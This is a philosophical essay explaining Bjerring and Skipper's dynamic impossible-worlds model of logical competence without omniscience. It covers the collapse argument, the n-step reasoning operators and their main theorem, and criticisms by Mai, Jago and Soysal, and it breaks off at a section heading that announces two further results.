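# Bjerring and Skipper's dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience

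## Why is it hard to describe a reasoner who is competent but not omniscient?

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical consequence of what one believes, including every logical truth. No person or computer has it, yet the standard formal model of belief attributes it to every agent. The model is easy to weaken but hard to weaken by the right amount, because ordinary reasoners do draw simple inferences. Most people who believe that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, will say yes at once when asked whether the streets are wet. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper propose a model of agents who can reason a little without believing everything that follows from their beliefs. Their proposal answers a negative result that Bjerring had developed in two earlier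 papers, which is that building a modest amount of logic into an agent's beliefs tends to make the agent logically omniscient.

### How omniscience gets in

The standard model, which goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, represents a state of belief by a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things might be. A world is accessible if the agent's beliefs leave it open, and the agent believes a proposition just in case it is true at all accessible worlds. Someone with no idea of the weather in Canberra has some accessible worlds where it is raining there and others where it is dry. When she learns that it is raining, the dry worlds are no longer accessible.

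Logical omniscience follows if an agent believes exactly what is true at every accessible world. Suppose an agent believes p, and q follows from p in classical logic. Then p is true at every accessible world. Possible worlds obey classical logic, so q is also true at each of those worlds, and the agent believes q. This holds however long the proof from p to q is. Every agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths are true at all possible worlds and therefore at all accessible ones.

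Bjerring and Skipper illustrate the problem with the Peano axioms, the standard assumptions about whole numbers, and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, and a 2026 problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics includes it among questions generally thought to be beyond current methods. It may well follow from the axioms. If it does, then on the standard model everyone who believes the axioms already believes the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation from the axioms proves this, so on the same model everyone who believes the axioms already believes the conjecture is false. Someone who believes the axioms could be as unsure as mathematicians actually are only if the axioms don't settle the question.

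Hintikka, in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted in 1989), conceded that the assumption of omniscience is "obviously mistaken" and seems to be a grave objection to the whole approach. The assumption is probably a harmless idealisation for some purposes, but it is no use for describing agents with limits or saying what rationality requires of them. A person who has not worked out a remote consequence of her beliefs need not be irrational.

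### What competence asks for

An agent who believed no consequences of her beliefs would not be logically omniscient, but she would be a poor model of anyone. Bjerring and Skipper describe someone about to leave the house who believes that she should wear a winter jacket if it snows heavily. She sees heavy snow and puts the jacket on. Her wish to stay healthy does not explain this by itself; she must also have combined her two beliefs. Skipper had already required that models capture this kind of competence in earlier work, published as Mattias Skipper Rasmussen, with a similar example about snow and cold. He conceded there that a bounded agent's knowledge need not obey any closure principle except the trivial one that she knows what she knows.

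Bjerring and Skipper measure how much reasoning an agent should be able to do by counting steps. The agent has a set R of inference rules, and each application of a rule is one step. The number of steps she can easily make is n. A sentence is a trivial consequence of some premises if she can derive it from them by at most n applications of rules in R. She is logically competent if she can infer at least the trivial consequences of her beliefs. The informal test, as in the wet streets example, is whether she can immediately answer yes when asked about such a consequence.

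Bjerring and Skipper leave the set of rules R and the number of steps n open because different reasoners find different inferences trivial. An experienced logician sees immediately that ¬q → ¬p entails ¬(p ∧ ¬q), but a first-year student may not. The choice of rules matters as much as the number of steps. If R contains only modus tollens (from p → q and ¬q, infer ¬p), then ¬p is the only trivial consequence of p → q and ¬q, however large n is.

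### Impossible worlds, with and without a logic

Hintikka's remedy was to add worlds that look possible to the agent but are not, because a contradictory hypothesis still seems possible to an agent who cannot see the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives one common definition of such worlds as ways things could not have been. Here it is enough to treat a world as a set of sentences, where a sentence is true at a world if it belongs to the set, and an impossible world as one that may break the laws of classical logic. The definition of belief is unchanged, except that accessible worlds may now be impossible. If one of them contains the Peano axioms but lacks Goldbach's conjecture, the agent can believe the axioms without believing the conjecture.

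Whether this approach can describe a competent reasoner depends on which impossible worlds there are. On the most liberal view, which the philosopher Francesco Berto calls the American stance, any set of sentences is a world. This view removes omniscience, but it removes competence too. For any two different sentences p and q, some world contains p and lacks q, so an agent may believe p and fail to believe q no matter how obviously q follows. There is even a world whose only truths are "It rains" and "It does not rain". Bjerring also raises a problem for theories of meaning. Many philosophers identify the content of a sentence with the worlds where it is true. With so many worlds, any two different sentences differ in content, and the contents carry no more information than the sentences themselves.

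The other familiar view, Berto's Australasian stance, holds that impossible worlds obey a logic weaker than the classical one, such as a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Agents may now miss classical consequences of their beliefs, but by the same three-line derivation as before, they believe every consequence in the weaker logic, however many steps away. A bounded reasoner can no more work out every consequence in a paraconsistent logic than in classical logic. Bjerring and Skipper also point out that this view misdescribes some bounded reasoners. A program that generates proofs in classical propositional logic reasons classically and falls short because it runs out of time and memory, so attributing omniscience in another logic to it misses the reason for its ignorance.

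We would like something in between, which includes worlds with hidden contradictions but excludes worlds with glaring ones. David Lewis wanted such a distinction. He wrote in a letter to the logician Graham Priest that he found himself reasoning about subtly impossible situations and rejecting whatever led to blatant impossibilities, but that the distinction between the two was "just what I don't understand".

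### Bjerring's theorem

Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), tried to draw Lewis's distinction and proved that, under one further assumption, nobody can. The theorem is that no space of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

- (R1) at least one world in the space is impossible;
- (R2) no world in it is partial;
- (R3) no world in it is blatantly impossible.

The argument is framed in terms of knowledge but applies equally to belief. It uses propositional logic, with ¬ and → as basic connectives and the others as abbreviations. A world is impossible if it is inconsistent, meaning that no classical assignment of truth values makes every sentence at the world true. A world is partial if it contains neither A nor ¬A for some sentence A, and maximal otherwise. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if an agent can derive some pair A and ¬A from it with at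 most one application of a rule. An inconsistent set that needs more applications is subtly inconsistent. A world is blatantly impossible if it contains a blatant inconsistency. Bjerring measures obviousness by steps rather than length, which is sensible because the denial of Goldbach's conjecture is short but not blatantly false.

The proof starts from a fact about consistent sets. Suppose a set of sentences satisfies two conditions for all A and B:

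(i) A is in the set if and only if ¬A is not.

(ii) A → B is in the set if and only if A is not in it or B is.

Then the set is consistent. To see this, we can count each atomic sentence as true if it is in the set and false if it is not. If truth matches membership in the set for A and B, then it also does for ¬A, by condition (i), and for A → B, by condition (ii). Applying these conditions to longer and longer sentences shows that every sentence in the set is true under this assignment.

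Any world that is maximal and inconsistent must break (i) or (ii). If it breaks (i), then, since it is maximal, it already contains a contradiction, A and ¬A, for some A. If it breaks (ii), it may contain A → B and A but not B. Being maximal, it then contains ¬B, and one application of modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) yields a contradiction. Or it may lack A → B although it lacks A or contains B. Since it is maximal, it then contains ¬(A → B), together with ¬A or B. Bjerring gives agents a rule that takes them in one step from ¬(A → B) to both A and ¬B, on the ground that a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Applying this rule once yields a contradiction, because A contradicts ¬A and ¬B contradicts B.

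So every maximal impossible world is blatantly impossible. Given (R2), a space that satisfies (R3) contains no impossible worlds, so its agents are omniscient, while a space that satisfies (R1) contains blatantly impossible worlds, which competent agents were supposed to exclude.

One of Bjerring's own examples is the set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C}. It is inconsistent, but refuting it takes two applications of modus ponens, one to reach B → C and another to reach C. By the one-step standard it is subtly inconsistent, and a limited reasoner might overlook the inconsistency. But no maximal world that contains the set is subtly inconsistent, because such a world must also contain either B → C or its negation. If it contains B → C, modus ponens with B gives C, which contradicts ¬C after one step. If it contains ¬(B → C), modus ponens with A and A → (B → C) gives B → C, which is again a contradiction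 after one step.

The special rule for negated conditionals only keeps the proof short. In *Problems in Epistemic Space* (2014), Bjerring gives a more general argument that works for any complete set of propositional rules. If a sentence that is not true at a maximal world can be proved from sentences that are true there, the proof has a first line that the world lacks. The world contains all the lines from which that line is derived, so it follows from them in one step. Because the world is maximal, it also contains the line's negation. The length of a refutation can keep an agent from noticing a contradiction only as long as the intermediate lines are unsettled, and a maximal world settles all of them.

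This makes (R2) the condition to question, as Bjerring also thought. His fairly light defence of it in 2013 was that maximal worlds keep the model close to the standard two-valued one, and that one can leave topics out of the language if the worry is that agents have never considered them. He did not claim that defenders of impossible worlds had to accept (R2), and he left open whether a space with partial worlds could succeed.

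### The collapse argument

Partial worlds escape the theorem. If the four sentences above are all that is true at a world, that world contains no contradiction within one step. But excluding blatantly contradictory worlds is no longer enough to make the agent competent. A world at which A ∧ B is the only truth contains no contradiction, yet if it is accessible, the agent believes neither A nor B, nor even the triviality A → A. So one also has to exclude worlds that omit what easily follows from their own contents. The obvious way is to require every world to contain all the trivial consequences of what is true at it. Bjerring argued in 2014 that requirements of this kind exclude too much, and Bjerring and Skipper gave the simplest version of the argument in 2019.

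Let n be 1, and let a world contain A, A → B, B → C and C → D. Deriving D from these sentences takes three applications of modus ponens, so D is not a trivial consequence of them. But B is, so the world must contain B. C is then a trivial consequence of B and B → C, so the world must contain C as well, and by the same reasoning D. The same would happen with a chain of a thousand conditionals. The limit n restricts the number of steps in each inference but not the number of inferences, since each new sentence can serve as a premise for the next. A world closed under trivial consequence is therefore closed under everything derivable in R, provided that n is at least 1. If R is complete for classical logic, the agent is again fully logically omniscient. With fewer rules, she may miss some classical consequences, but she is still credited with the conclusion of every proof in R, however long.

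The argument depends on closure under inferences with several premises, but the 2019 paper's wording is a little loose. Its closure principle covers only the consequences of a single proposition p, which is too weak. A world containing only the sentences that follow from A alone or from A → B alone is closed under every inference from one premise, yet it lacks B, which follows only from the two together. In the argument itself, though, Bjerring and Skipper require the world to contain the trivial consequences of its truths taken as a set, and with that requirement the reasoning is sound.

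One might try to block the collapse by requiring competence only for inferences from a single premise. Robert Stalnaker's defence of the possible-worlds model relies partly on fragmentation, the idea that a person's beliefs fall into separate bodies which she may never bring together, and a philosopher who accepts this might reject closure under inferences from several premises. But the wet streets and the winter jacket, the examples that motivated requiring competence, are both cases of modus ponens, which has two premises. A model restricted to single-premise inferences would therefore not secure competence in those cases.

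A smaller qualification is that many textbook proof systems let one assume something temporarily, reason from it, and then discharge the assumption. The lines in between do not follow from the premises alone, so a world closed under trivial consequence need not contain them. In a 2014 paper, Bjerring avoids this by using systems in which agents reason only from axioms and premises. Such systems are complete for propositional logic, so the restriction matters little.

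The theorem and the collapse argument thus rest on different conditions. The theorem rules out contradictions that lie within one step, and it applies to maximal worlds because only there does the absence of a sentence guarantee the presence of its negation. The collapse argument uses neither negation nor maximality, but requires a world to contain whatever easily follows from its truths. The set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C} shows the difference. As a partial world it is free of blatant contradiction, yet it violates closure because it lacks B → C. Adding B → C would require adding C, which contradicts ¬C. A maximal world that lacks a one-step consequence of its truths, however, contains the negation of that consequence and so is blatantly impossible. A maximal world without blatant inconsistencies is therefore already closed under single steps, so the collapse argument applies to it.

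It also applies more widely than the theorem, because it doesn't depend on worlds. As Bjerring and Skipper observe, no agent can believe a set of premises, believe every trivial consequence of what she believes, and yet fail to believe some conclusion that R yields from those premises. Neither a different choice of worlds nor a different account of belief avoids this result. They give up the assumption that a competent agent already believes the trivial consequences of her beliefs. The person who says yes to the question about the wet streets may not have believed it until she was asked. On their view, her competence is the ability to come to believe it when asked.

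## How does the dynamic model work, and what does it prove?

If competence is the ability to come to believe something, a model of it needs a belief state before the reasoning, one after it, and a rule for getting from the first to the second. The Leipzig researcher Ho Ngoc Duc tried this before Bjerring and Skipper, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), which proposed to "dynamize" epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. On Duc's view, an agent who accepts modus ponens and knows A and A → B will know B if she performs the inference, but she does not know it automatically.

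Duc first considered a separate operator for each inference rule, but thought this would be unwieldy and that usually only the outcome of the reasoning matters. He settled on a single operator, ⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩A means that A is true after some course of thought. Writing K for "the agent knows", his system proves ⟨F⟩KA for every propositional tautology A, but does not in general prove KA. His agents are therefore not omniscient, but they can come to know any tautology by reasoning. However, ⟨F⟩ does not count the steps involved, so a tautology whose shortest proof runs to a million lines is available to the agent in the same sense as A → A. Duc also gave only axioms and rules, and left open what kind of model would make them true.

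Rasmussen's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (2015) restored the rules and assigned each a level of effort. In his logic, an agent who knows ¬¬A and A → B will know A ∧ B after applying double negation elimination, modus ponens and conjunction introduction, in that order, and the formula records the effort of each application. This logic was also a system of axioms. Rasmussen only sketched the models, in which impossible worlds can be as illogical as one likes and reasoning is a transition from one model to another. The 2019 paper carries out that sketch. It still counts rule applications but doesn't name the rules or distinguish them by effort, so every application counts as one step.

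### Worlds and their expansions

The language has atomic sentences, ¬ and ∧ (with → as an abbreviation), a belief operator B, and operators ⟨n⟩ and [n] for each n = 0, 1, 2, .... ⟨n⟩p is read as "p is the case after some n steps of reasoning", and [n]p as "p is the case after any n steps of reasoning". In both, "n steps" means at most n.

A model M consists of a set of possible worlds, a set of impossible worlds, a function f that gives the set f(w) of worlds accessible from each world w, and a function V that assigns a set of sentences to each world. At a possible world, V determines which atomic sentences are true, and the usual classical clauses determine the truth of longer ones. At an impossible world, V(w) is the set of all sentences true there, and a sentence is false if its negation is in V(w). A sentence can therefore be both true and false at an impossible world, or neither.

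Bjerring and Skipper then adopt a comprehension principle, according to which, for any set of sentences that is incomplete, inconsistent or both, there is an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. This is the American stance again, with {p} and {p, ¬p} both counting as worlds. The model drops two of the three conditions in Bjerring's 2013 theorem: (R2), which bans partial worlds, and (R3), which bans blatantly impossible ones. The theorem therefore does not apply to it.

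An agent may therefore believe both p and ¬p. Bjerring and Skipper leave open whether she can then infer anything at all. She can if R contains a rule that yields anything from a contradiction, but not if R comes from a paraconsistent logic.

Since the worlds obey no logic, competence has to come from somewhere else. It comes from the notion of an n-expansion. Write Γ ⊢ⁿ q if q follows from the set Γ within n steps in R, where members of Γ themselves take zero steps. If w is impossible, its n-expansions are the impossible worlds w′ such that

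- V(w) ⊆ V(w′), so that nothing true at w is lost, and
- V(w) ⊢ⁿ q for every q in V(w′), so that nothing is added that lies more than n steps away.

The only n-expansion of a possible world is the world itself, the idea being that it already contains whatever follows from its truths. The set of all n-expansions of w is the n-radius of w, written wⁿ. Every world belongs to its own n-radius, because an expansion need not add anything.

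For example, let R contain only modus ponens, and suppose that exactly one world u is accessible from a possible world w, with V(u) = {p, p → q, q → r}. This set is incomplete, so comprehension guarantees that such a world exists. One application of modus ponens can add only q, so a 1-expansion of u contains either the original three sentences or those three and q. A second application can add r. One 2-expansion adds r but leaves out q, since an expansion need not keep the intermediate lines of a derivation.

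### From one belief state to another

An agent usually has many accessible worlds, and reasoning should act on all of them. Bjerring and Skipper use a choice function C for this. Given a collection of sets of worlds, C returns every set formed by picking exactly one world from each set in the collection. For instance, given {{w₁, w₂}, {w₃}}, C returns {w₁, w₃} and {w₂, w₃}.

Now take the n-radius of each world accessible from w, and pick one n-expansion from each. Let M′ be a model that is just like M except that the chosen expansions are now the worlds accessible from w. Any such M′, considered at w, is n-accessible from M at w. It represents a belief state that the agent can enter with up to n steps of reasoning. The truth conditions at a possible world w are then:

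- Bp is true at w in M if and only if p is true at every world in f(w).
- ⟨n⟩p is true at w in M if and only if p is true at w in some model n-accessible from M at w.
- [n]p is true at w in M if and only if p is true at w in every model n-accessible from M at w.

These sentences, like all others, are true at an impossible world if they are on its list. Validity is defined over possible worlds only, so a conclusion follows from some premises if, in every model, it is true at every possible world where the premises are true.

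In the example, Bq is false at w, because q is not on u's list. ⟨1⟩Bq is true, because we can replace u by the 1-expansion that contains q. ⟨1⟩Br is false, because no 1-expansion of u contains r. ⟨2⟩Br is true. So the agent doesn't believe q, but is one step away from believing it and two steps away from believing r. We can also put the operators in sequence. ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩Br is true, because the first step makes q available as a premise for the second.

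[n]Bp is equivalent to Bp, at least when p is not about the agent's own beliefs. An agent can take n steps without inferring anything new, which leaves every accessible world as it was. So if [n]Bp is true, p must be true at all the unexpanded worlds, and Bp is true as well. Conversely, expansions never delete anything, so if she believes p now, she will still believe it after any n steps. In the example, [1]Bq is therefore false, just as Bq is. Bjerring and Skipper concede that this makes [n]Bp "somewhat uninteresting", but it follows from how the operator is read.

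### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns an agent who may need some reasoning to reach her premises as well as her conclusion. Suppose that {p₁, …, pₖ} ⊢ⁿ q. Then from ⟨m₁⟩Bp₁, …, ⟨mₖ⟩Bpₖ it follows that

⟨m₁ + … + mₖ + n⟩Bq.

In Bjerring and Skipper's example, an agent can come to believe p after 1 step and p → q after 2. She can then infer q with one application of modus ponens, so she can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

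The proof covers each accessible world v separately. If v is impossible, pᵢ can be derived from the truths at v within mᵢ steps, because the agent can come to believe pᵢ within mᵢ steps. Deriving all the premises takes at most m₁ + … + mₖ steps, and n more steps yield q. The paper assumes here that R is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never invalidate a derivation. Adding q to V(v) therefore gives a set that meets the requirements for an expansion within the total number of steps, and by comprehension there is a world with that set of truths. If v is possible, it stays as it is, and q should already be true there. Choosing these expansions for all accessible worlds gives a model in which the agent believes q.

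Two corollaries follow. The first, n-distribution, covers the case where the agent already believes the premises, so all the mᵢ are zero. If {p₁, …, pₖ} ⊢ⁿ q, then Bp₁, …, Bpₖ together entail ⟨n⟩Bq. The second, n-necessitation, covers the case with no premises. If R proves p in n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bp is valid. These corollaries replace two principles of standard doxastic logic, the logic of belief. Under axiom K, an agent who believes p and p → q also believes q, and under the rule of necessitation, she believes every theorem. The new principles guarantee only that she can come to believe these conclusions in n steps of reasoning.

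The collapse argument fails in the dynamic model because the steps of reasoning add up. In the example, the agent believes p and p → q, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true. From ⟨1⟩Bq and B(q → r), the theorem yields ⟨2⟩Br rather than ⟨1⟩Br. The collapse argument works only if the agent already believes each trivial consequence of her beliefs and can use it as a premise without taking a further step. In the dynamic model, reaching a conclusion at the end of a chain of a thousand conditionals takes a thousand steps. If R is complete for classical propositional logic, she can reach every classical consequence of her beliefs in some number n of steps, so ideal reasoners are a limiting case.

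### What the proof leaves out

Besides monotonicity, the proof needs R to be sound, meaning that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood at a possible world. Suppose that R contains the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which takes an agent from p → q and q to p, and that the only accessible world is a possible world where q is true and p is false. The agent believes p → q and q, so n-distribution implies that ⟨1⟩Bp is true. But possible worlds never expand, and p is false at this one, so ⟨1⟩Bp is false. Rasmussen remarked in 2015 that one could drop soundness when modelling belief rather than knowledge, but the 2019 model needs it unless possible worlds may expand too. This matters for describing people who reason badly, because an inclination to commit a fallacy cannot lead them to its conclusion as long as some accessible possible world is a counterexample.

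The comprehension principle also has a gap, because it guarantees impossible worlds only for sets that are incomplete or inconsistent. Let Γ be the set of all truths at some possible world, including p, p → q and q. Removing q leaves an incomplete set, so there is an impossible world x with exactly those truths. If x is the only accessible world, the agent believes p and p → q, and should be able to infer q by modus ponens. If the rules are sound, the only expansion of x that contains q would have exactly Γ as its truths. But Γ is complete and consistent, so nothing guarantees an impossible world for it, and the definition does not let an impossible world expand into a possible one. In a model without an impossible world for Γ, ⟨1⟩Bq is false and the theorem fails.

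We can easily repair this by extending the principle to all sets of sentences, so that every set is the list of truths at some world classed as impossible. A few of these worlds will obey classical logic, but that seems harmless, since the paper says only that impossible worlds need not be complete or logically closed. Bruni's *Review of “A Dynamic Solution to the Problem of Logical Omniscience”* (2019), written for *Mathematical Reviews*, restates the theorem without mentioning either gap.

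Beliefs about one's own beliefs cause a further problem, because the theorem covers all sentences of the language, including those that contain B, and reasoning can make such sentences false. If an agent correctly believes that she does not believe q and then infers q, her belief about herself becomes false. Suppose two worlds are accessible from w: w itself, where p and q are true, and an impossible world where the only truths are p, p → q, Bq and ¬Bq. At the start, B¬Bq is true at w. After one application of modus ponens at the impossible world, BBq is true instead. If R also allows conjunction introduction, the theorem implies that two steps can bring her to believe Bq ∧ ¬Bq. But she cannot come to believe this, because w is possible and remains accessible, and no contradiction is ever true there. Duc had seen this difficulty, and his axiom that agents keep what they know allows sentences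 such as KA but excludes ones such as ¬KA, which further reasoning can make false. The proof of Theorem 1 works under a stricter limit, that its premises and conclusion contain neither B nor the dynamic operators, provided that R is sound and the wider comprehension principle holds.

### Mai's criticisms and his alternative

Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, calls the idea behind the model very promising but has three complaints about how it works. One is that the truth conditions for ⟨n⟩ are syntactic because they refer to formulas and inference rules, whereas a semantics should preferably use worlds and sets of worlds. Mai does not press this objection hard, and he grants that every serious attempt to avoid omniscience uses syntactic objects somewhere. It would also be odd to object to rules in a theory of what agents can infer by applying rules.

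He has a better case when he says that the semantics is complicated, which makes it harder to study the logic's general properties and to build models for particular applications. Bjerring and Skipper give no axiom system for their logic. Our example needed only a few worlds, but comprehension requires every model to contain uncountably many, one for each incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences.

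The remaining complaint is that the choices the semantics depends on may not exist. Mai takes C to return choice sets in the strict mathematical sense, meaning sets that share exactly one element with each of the given sets, and he has C return nothing unless the given sets are disjoint. He worries about collections of radii such as {w}, {w, v} and {v}, which has no choice set. This particular collection cannot arise, because every world belongs to its own radius. The radius of w would have to be {w} and the radius of v would have to be {v}, so no world could have the radius {w, v}.

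Overlapping radii are common, however. Suppose the accessible worlds are u, whose truths are p, p → q and q → r, and u′, which contains these and q. Then u′ belongs to the 1-radius of both worlds. On Mai's reading, C returns nothing here, so no model is 1-accessible and ⟨1⟩Bq is false, although the agent believes p and p → q. But Bjerring and Skipper define a choice as the result of picking one element from each set, which allows us to pick the same element twice. If we pick u′ both times, it is the only accessible world afterwards and ⟨1⟩Bq is true, so the problem is in Mai's restatement, not in the original definition.

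Mai's own proposal, realization logic, treats reasoning as the elimination of worlds. It adapts public announcement logic, which models how agents learn from a truthful announcement by discarding the worlds where it is false. The formula [A]C means that C holds after the agent realizes that A. To evaluate it at a world where A is true, we delete the impossible worlds where A is not true, keep all the possible ones, and check whether C holds in what remains. If A is false at the world, [A]C counts as true. Mai proves that if A → C is valid and C contains no knowledge or realization operators, then KA → [C]KC is valid. An agent who knows A need not know C, but she will know C once she realizes that it is true.

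This is much simpler than choosing expansions, but deleting worlds can give the agent knowledge that her reasoning doesn't support. Suppose u and the possible world w are the only worlds accessible from w, and q is true at w. If the agent realizes that q, u is deleted because q is not on its list. Only w is left, so she now knows everything that is true at w, including facts that have nothing to do with q. This can be prevented if the model includes, from the start, other accessible worlds that contain q and little else. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, these worlds replace u when the agent reasons, and they do not have to be accessible beforehand.

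Realization logic also has no counterpart to n. Mai leaves aside how realizations relate to acts of inference, and his result holds for every valid A → C, however long its shortest proof. Someone who knows p and a chain of conditionals leading from p to r is therefore one realization away from r, whether the chain has two conditionals or a thousand. In this respect, realization logic is closer to Duc's logic than to Bjerring and Skipper's, which it is meant to improve on.

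## Does the model capture what a reasoner can infer?

The collapse argument shows that an agent who is not logically omniscient must fail to believe some trivial consequence of her beliefs. Bjerring and Skipper see nothing wrong with this as long as she can infer the consequences she misses. Mark Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, draws the same conclusion from the collapse but finds it much more troubling. He calls such a case an epistemic oversight, and holds that we can never attribute a particular one to an agent without treating her as irrational. His paper is about knowledge, but he thinks almost all of it also applies to belief.

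### Where does belief give out?

Jago's solution is that oversights exist but are never determinate. Suppose an agent knows the premises of a long proof but not its conclusion, and every step is trivial. Her knowledge must stop at some step, but Jago holds that we can never rightly assert of any particular step that it stops there. He compares this to the sorites paradox. A party guest who takes three sweets from a box isn't greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can name the smallest number that makes a guest greedy. In his formal models it is vague which worlds are accessible, and he shows that an agent never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of what she determinately knows.

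Bjerring and Skipper raise five objections to this, and the most forceful is a simple counterexample. In it, an artificial agent believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only new sentence she can infer is p₂. Since she must miss at least one trivial consequence of her beliefs, she determinately misses p₂.

Jago's distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs suggests a reply. An example of an implicit belief is that the world won't end before next week, which people rely on in making plans without ever considering it. Jago says that a good but fallible test for implicit belief is whether a sincere and attentive agent would assent if asked. The artificial agent would assent to p₂, so by this test she already believes it, and it was a mistake to describe her as believing only the sentences on the list. However, she then determinately misses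 p₃ instead. It follows in one step from p₂ and p₂ → p₃, both of which she now counts as believing, but she can't assent to it because that would take two applications of modus ponens.

The example therefore counts against Jago's view whichever way we count her beliefs, unless he denies that an agent with such a sharp limit is rational. His view is much more plausible for people, whose limits are not sharp. But the dynamic model can allow for this by treating n as vague, without requiring all oversights to be indeterminate.

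We also need to explain why the same agent immediately answers yes when someone asks her about p₂. On the dynamic model, she does so because she believes p₁ and p₁ → p₂ and can apply modus ponens once. Saying that it is indeterminate whether she believes p₂ does not explain her answer. Bjerring and Skipper add that if we asked a competent agent about all the trivial consequences of her beliefs, one at a time, she would say yes to each. We would then have good evidence that she believes every one of them, although we know that she must fail to believe at least one.

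This last puzzle seems less serious to me than the others, because her answers may be evidence only of what she believes after hearing the questions.

Jago can say this too, since he accepts that explicit deduction extends a person's knowledge. But then her assent no longer shows that she already believed the answer, as he needs it to when he uses the test to reject the simple suggestion that people miss trivial consequences when their minds wander.

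Bjerring and Skipper also object that the comparison with the sorites assumes what it is meant to support. We have to avoid naming the step where an agent's belief stops only if naming it would show that she is irrational, and they deny that it would. An agent who can infer p₂ whenever she needs it can use it in reasoning and action, even if she doesn't believe it yet.

### Does she already believe the answer?

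Both sides use the same test, but Jago treats a ready yes as a sign that someone already has the belief, while Bjerring and Skipper treat it as a sign that they can form it. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal agrees with Jago. On her view, someone who can immediately answer that the streets are wet already believes it before being asked. We believe many more things than we are thinking about at any moment, and on the usual dispositional view, beliefs explain what people can do, including answer questions. Soysal thinks the dynamic model's most important disadvantage is that it treats such beliefs as ones we have yet to form.

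Bjerring and Skipper use the collapse argument to deny that an agent who answers readily already believed the answer. But the argument only shows that prior belief can't explain every ready answer. It leaves open that the agent already believes that the streets are wet but doesn't believe some other trivial consequence.

Soysal's own model uses this gap. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and she believes the sentence if and only if the algorithm returns "yes" within a certain time. Logical competence is then a constraint on the algorithm. For example, if a competent agent can say yes to p within i units of time and to q within j, she can say yes to p ∧ q within i + j + k, for some small k.

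Suppose the threshold for belief is 10 units, and the agent needs 6 units to answer yes to p, 6 to answer yes to q, and 1 more to combine them. She believes p and she believes q. Answering yes to p ∧ q takes her 13 units, so she does not believe the conjunction, although it is one rule application away from her beliefs. The collapse argument omits the units needed to reach the premises, which need not be zero just because she believes them. Soysal concludes, against Jago, that an agent can determinately know two sentences and determinately fail to know their conjunction.

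The result is different for the wet streets. Soysal states constraints only for "and" and "not". These don't guarantee modus ponens by themselves, but Soysal allows similar constraints for other connectives. If each premise takes 1 unit and modus ponens takes another, the agent can answer after 3 units, so she already believes that the streets are wet. Each further conditional in a chain adds 2 units. She therefore believes the conclusions she can reach with up to four conditionals, which take at most 9 units, but not the one that needs five, which takes 11.

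If a ready answer amounts to prior belief, then an agent who has a ready answer about every trivial consequence of her beliefs is logically omniscient. To avoid this result, Soysal has to accept that competent agents will sometimes lack a ready answer, even about a simple conjunction. Bjerring and Skipper instead keep the ready answers and deny that they amount to prior belief. In the wet streets example, at least, Soysal's verdict is closer to how we ordinarily talk about belief.

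The two models are closer than this suggests, because Theorem 1 adds up steps in the same way. Suppose we read B as explicit belief, and say that an agent implicitly believes whatever she can come to believe explicitly within 10 steps. If she can reach p and q in 6 steps each, Theorem 1 guarantees that she can reach p ∧ q in 13 steps, but not in 10. Implicit belief in this sense includes the belief that the streets are wet, and it does not collapse. Bjerring and Skipper don't propose this reading, but their formalism permits it, and it would answer much of the objection.

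Soysal's model also explains less than it may seem to. An agent in it believes a sentence exactly when she would answer yes in time, so saying that she answers yes because she believes it explains little. The explanation lies in the algorithm that produces her answer, and the model doesn't specify how that algorithm works. The constraints on "not" are also fairly demanding. A competent agent who says yes to p must say no to ¬p, so she can never believe both, whereas Bjerring and Skipper's agents can.

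### Can she find the inference?

Soysal also objects that the number of steps is a poor measure of how easy an inference is, and reading ⟨n⟩B as implicit belief does not help with this objection. An agent may answer a question instantly because she remembers the result, even if its shortest proof is very long. She may also fail to find a short proof because there are too many possible inferences to try. With 100 beliefs, for instance, conjunction introduction alone gives her 10,000 possible conclusions in a single step, counting different orders and repeated conjuncts.

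The difficulty comes from the definition of ⟨n⟩Bq, which requires only that some sequence of at most n steps leads to q. A short sequence of turns will open any combination safe, but someone who doesn't know the combination can't open it immediately. Similarly, an agent who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is, might never think of applying modus ponens to these two beliefs, or might do so only after what Soysal calls "a long and tedious search".

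Berto and Jago made a very similar point in 2019, in response to an earlier draft of the dynamic model. According to Soysal, that draft defined the test for competence by what the agent will answer, while the published version uses what she is able to answer. This requirement is weaker, but the problem remains, because being able to answer immediately still takes more than the existence of a short proof.

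To explain how she finds it, Bjerring and Skipper suggest that the question itself "primes her to infer q". This is a good idea for simple cases. Knowing that she is looking for q, the agent can search her beliefs for a conditional that ends in q and check whether she believes its first part, which is quick even with 100 beliefs. Priming helps less with longer derivations, since the intermediate lines may look nothing like the conclusion.

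But the formal model does not contain this idea. ⟨n⟩Bq has the same truth value whether or not anyone asks about q, and [n]Bq is true only if the agent already believes q. The test requires a condition between these two, that the agent believes q after the steps she would actually take if asked.

Adding rules to R would solve only part of this problem. A rule that yields a remembered theorem in one step would handle long proofs that are easy to recall, but no added rule can account for short proofs that are hard to find. For that, we would have to restrict modus ponens to the premises the agent would think of combining, and we would then be building into the rules what we wanted the model to explain. Soysal notes that every algorithm corresponds to some formal system, but the rules of such a system would look nothing like modus ponens.

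### Two consequences of the definitions

Even if we set aside the problem of search, Bjerring and Skipper's definitions do not quite measure what an agent can infer from her beliefs. Two results they do not mention follow from these definitions.

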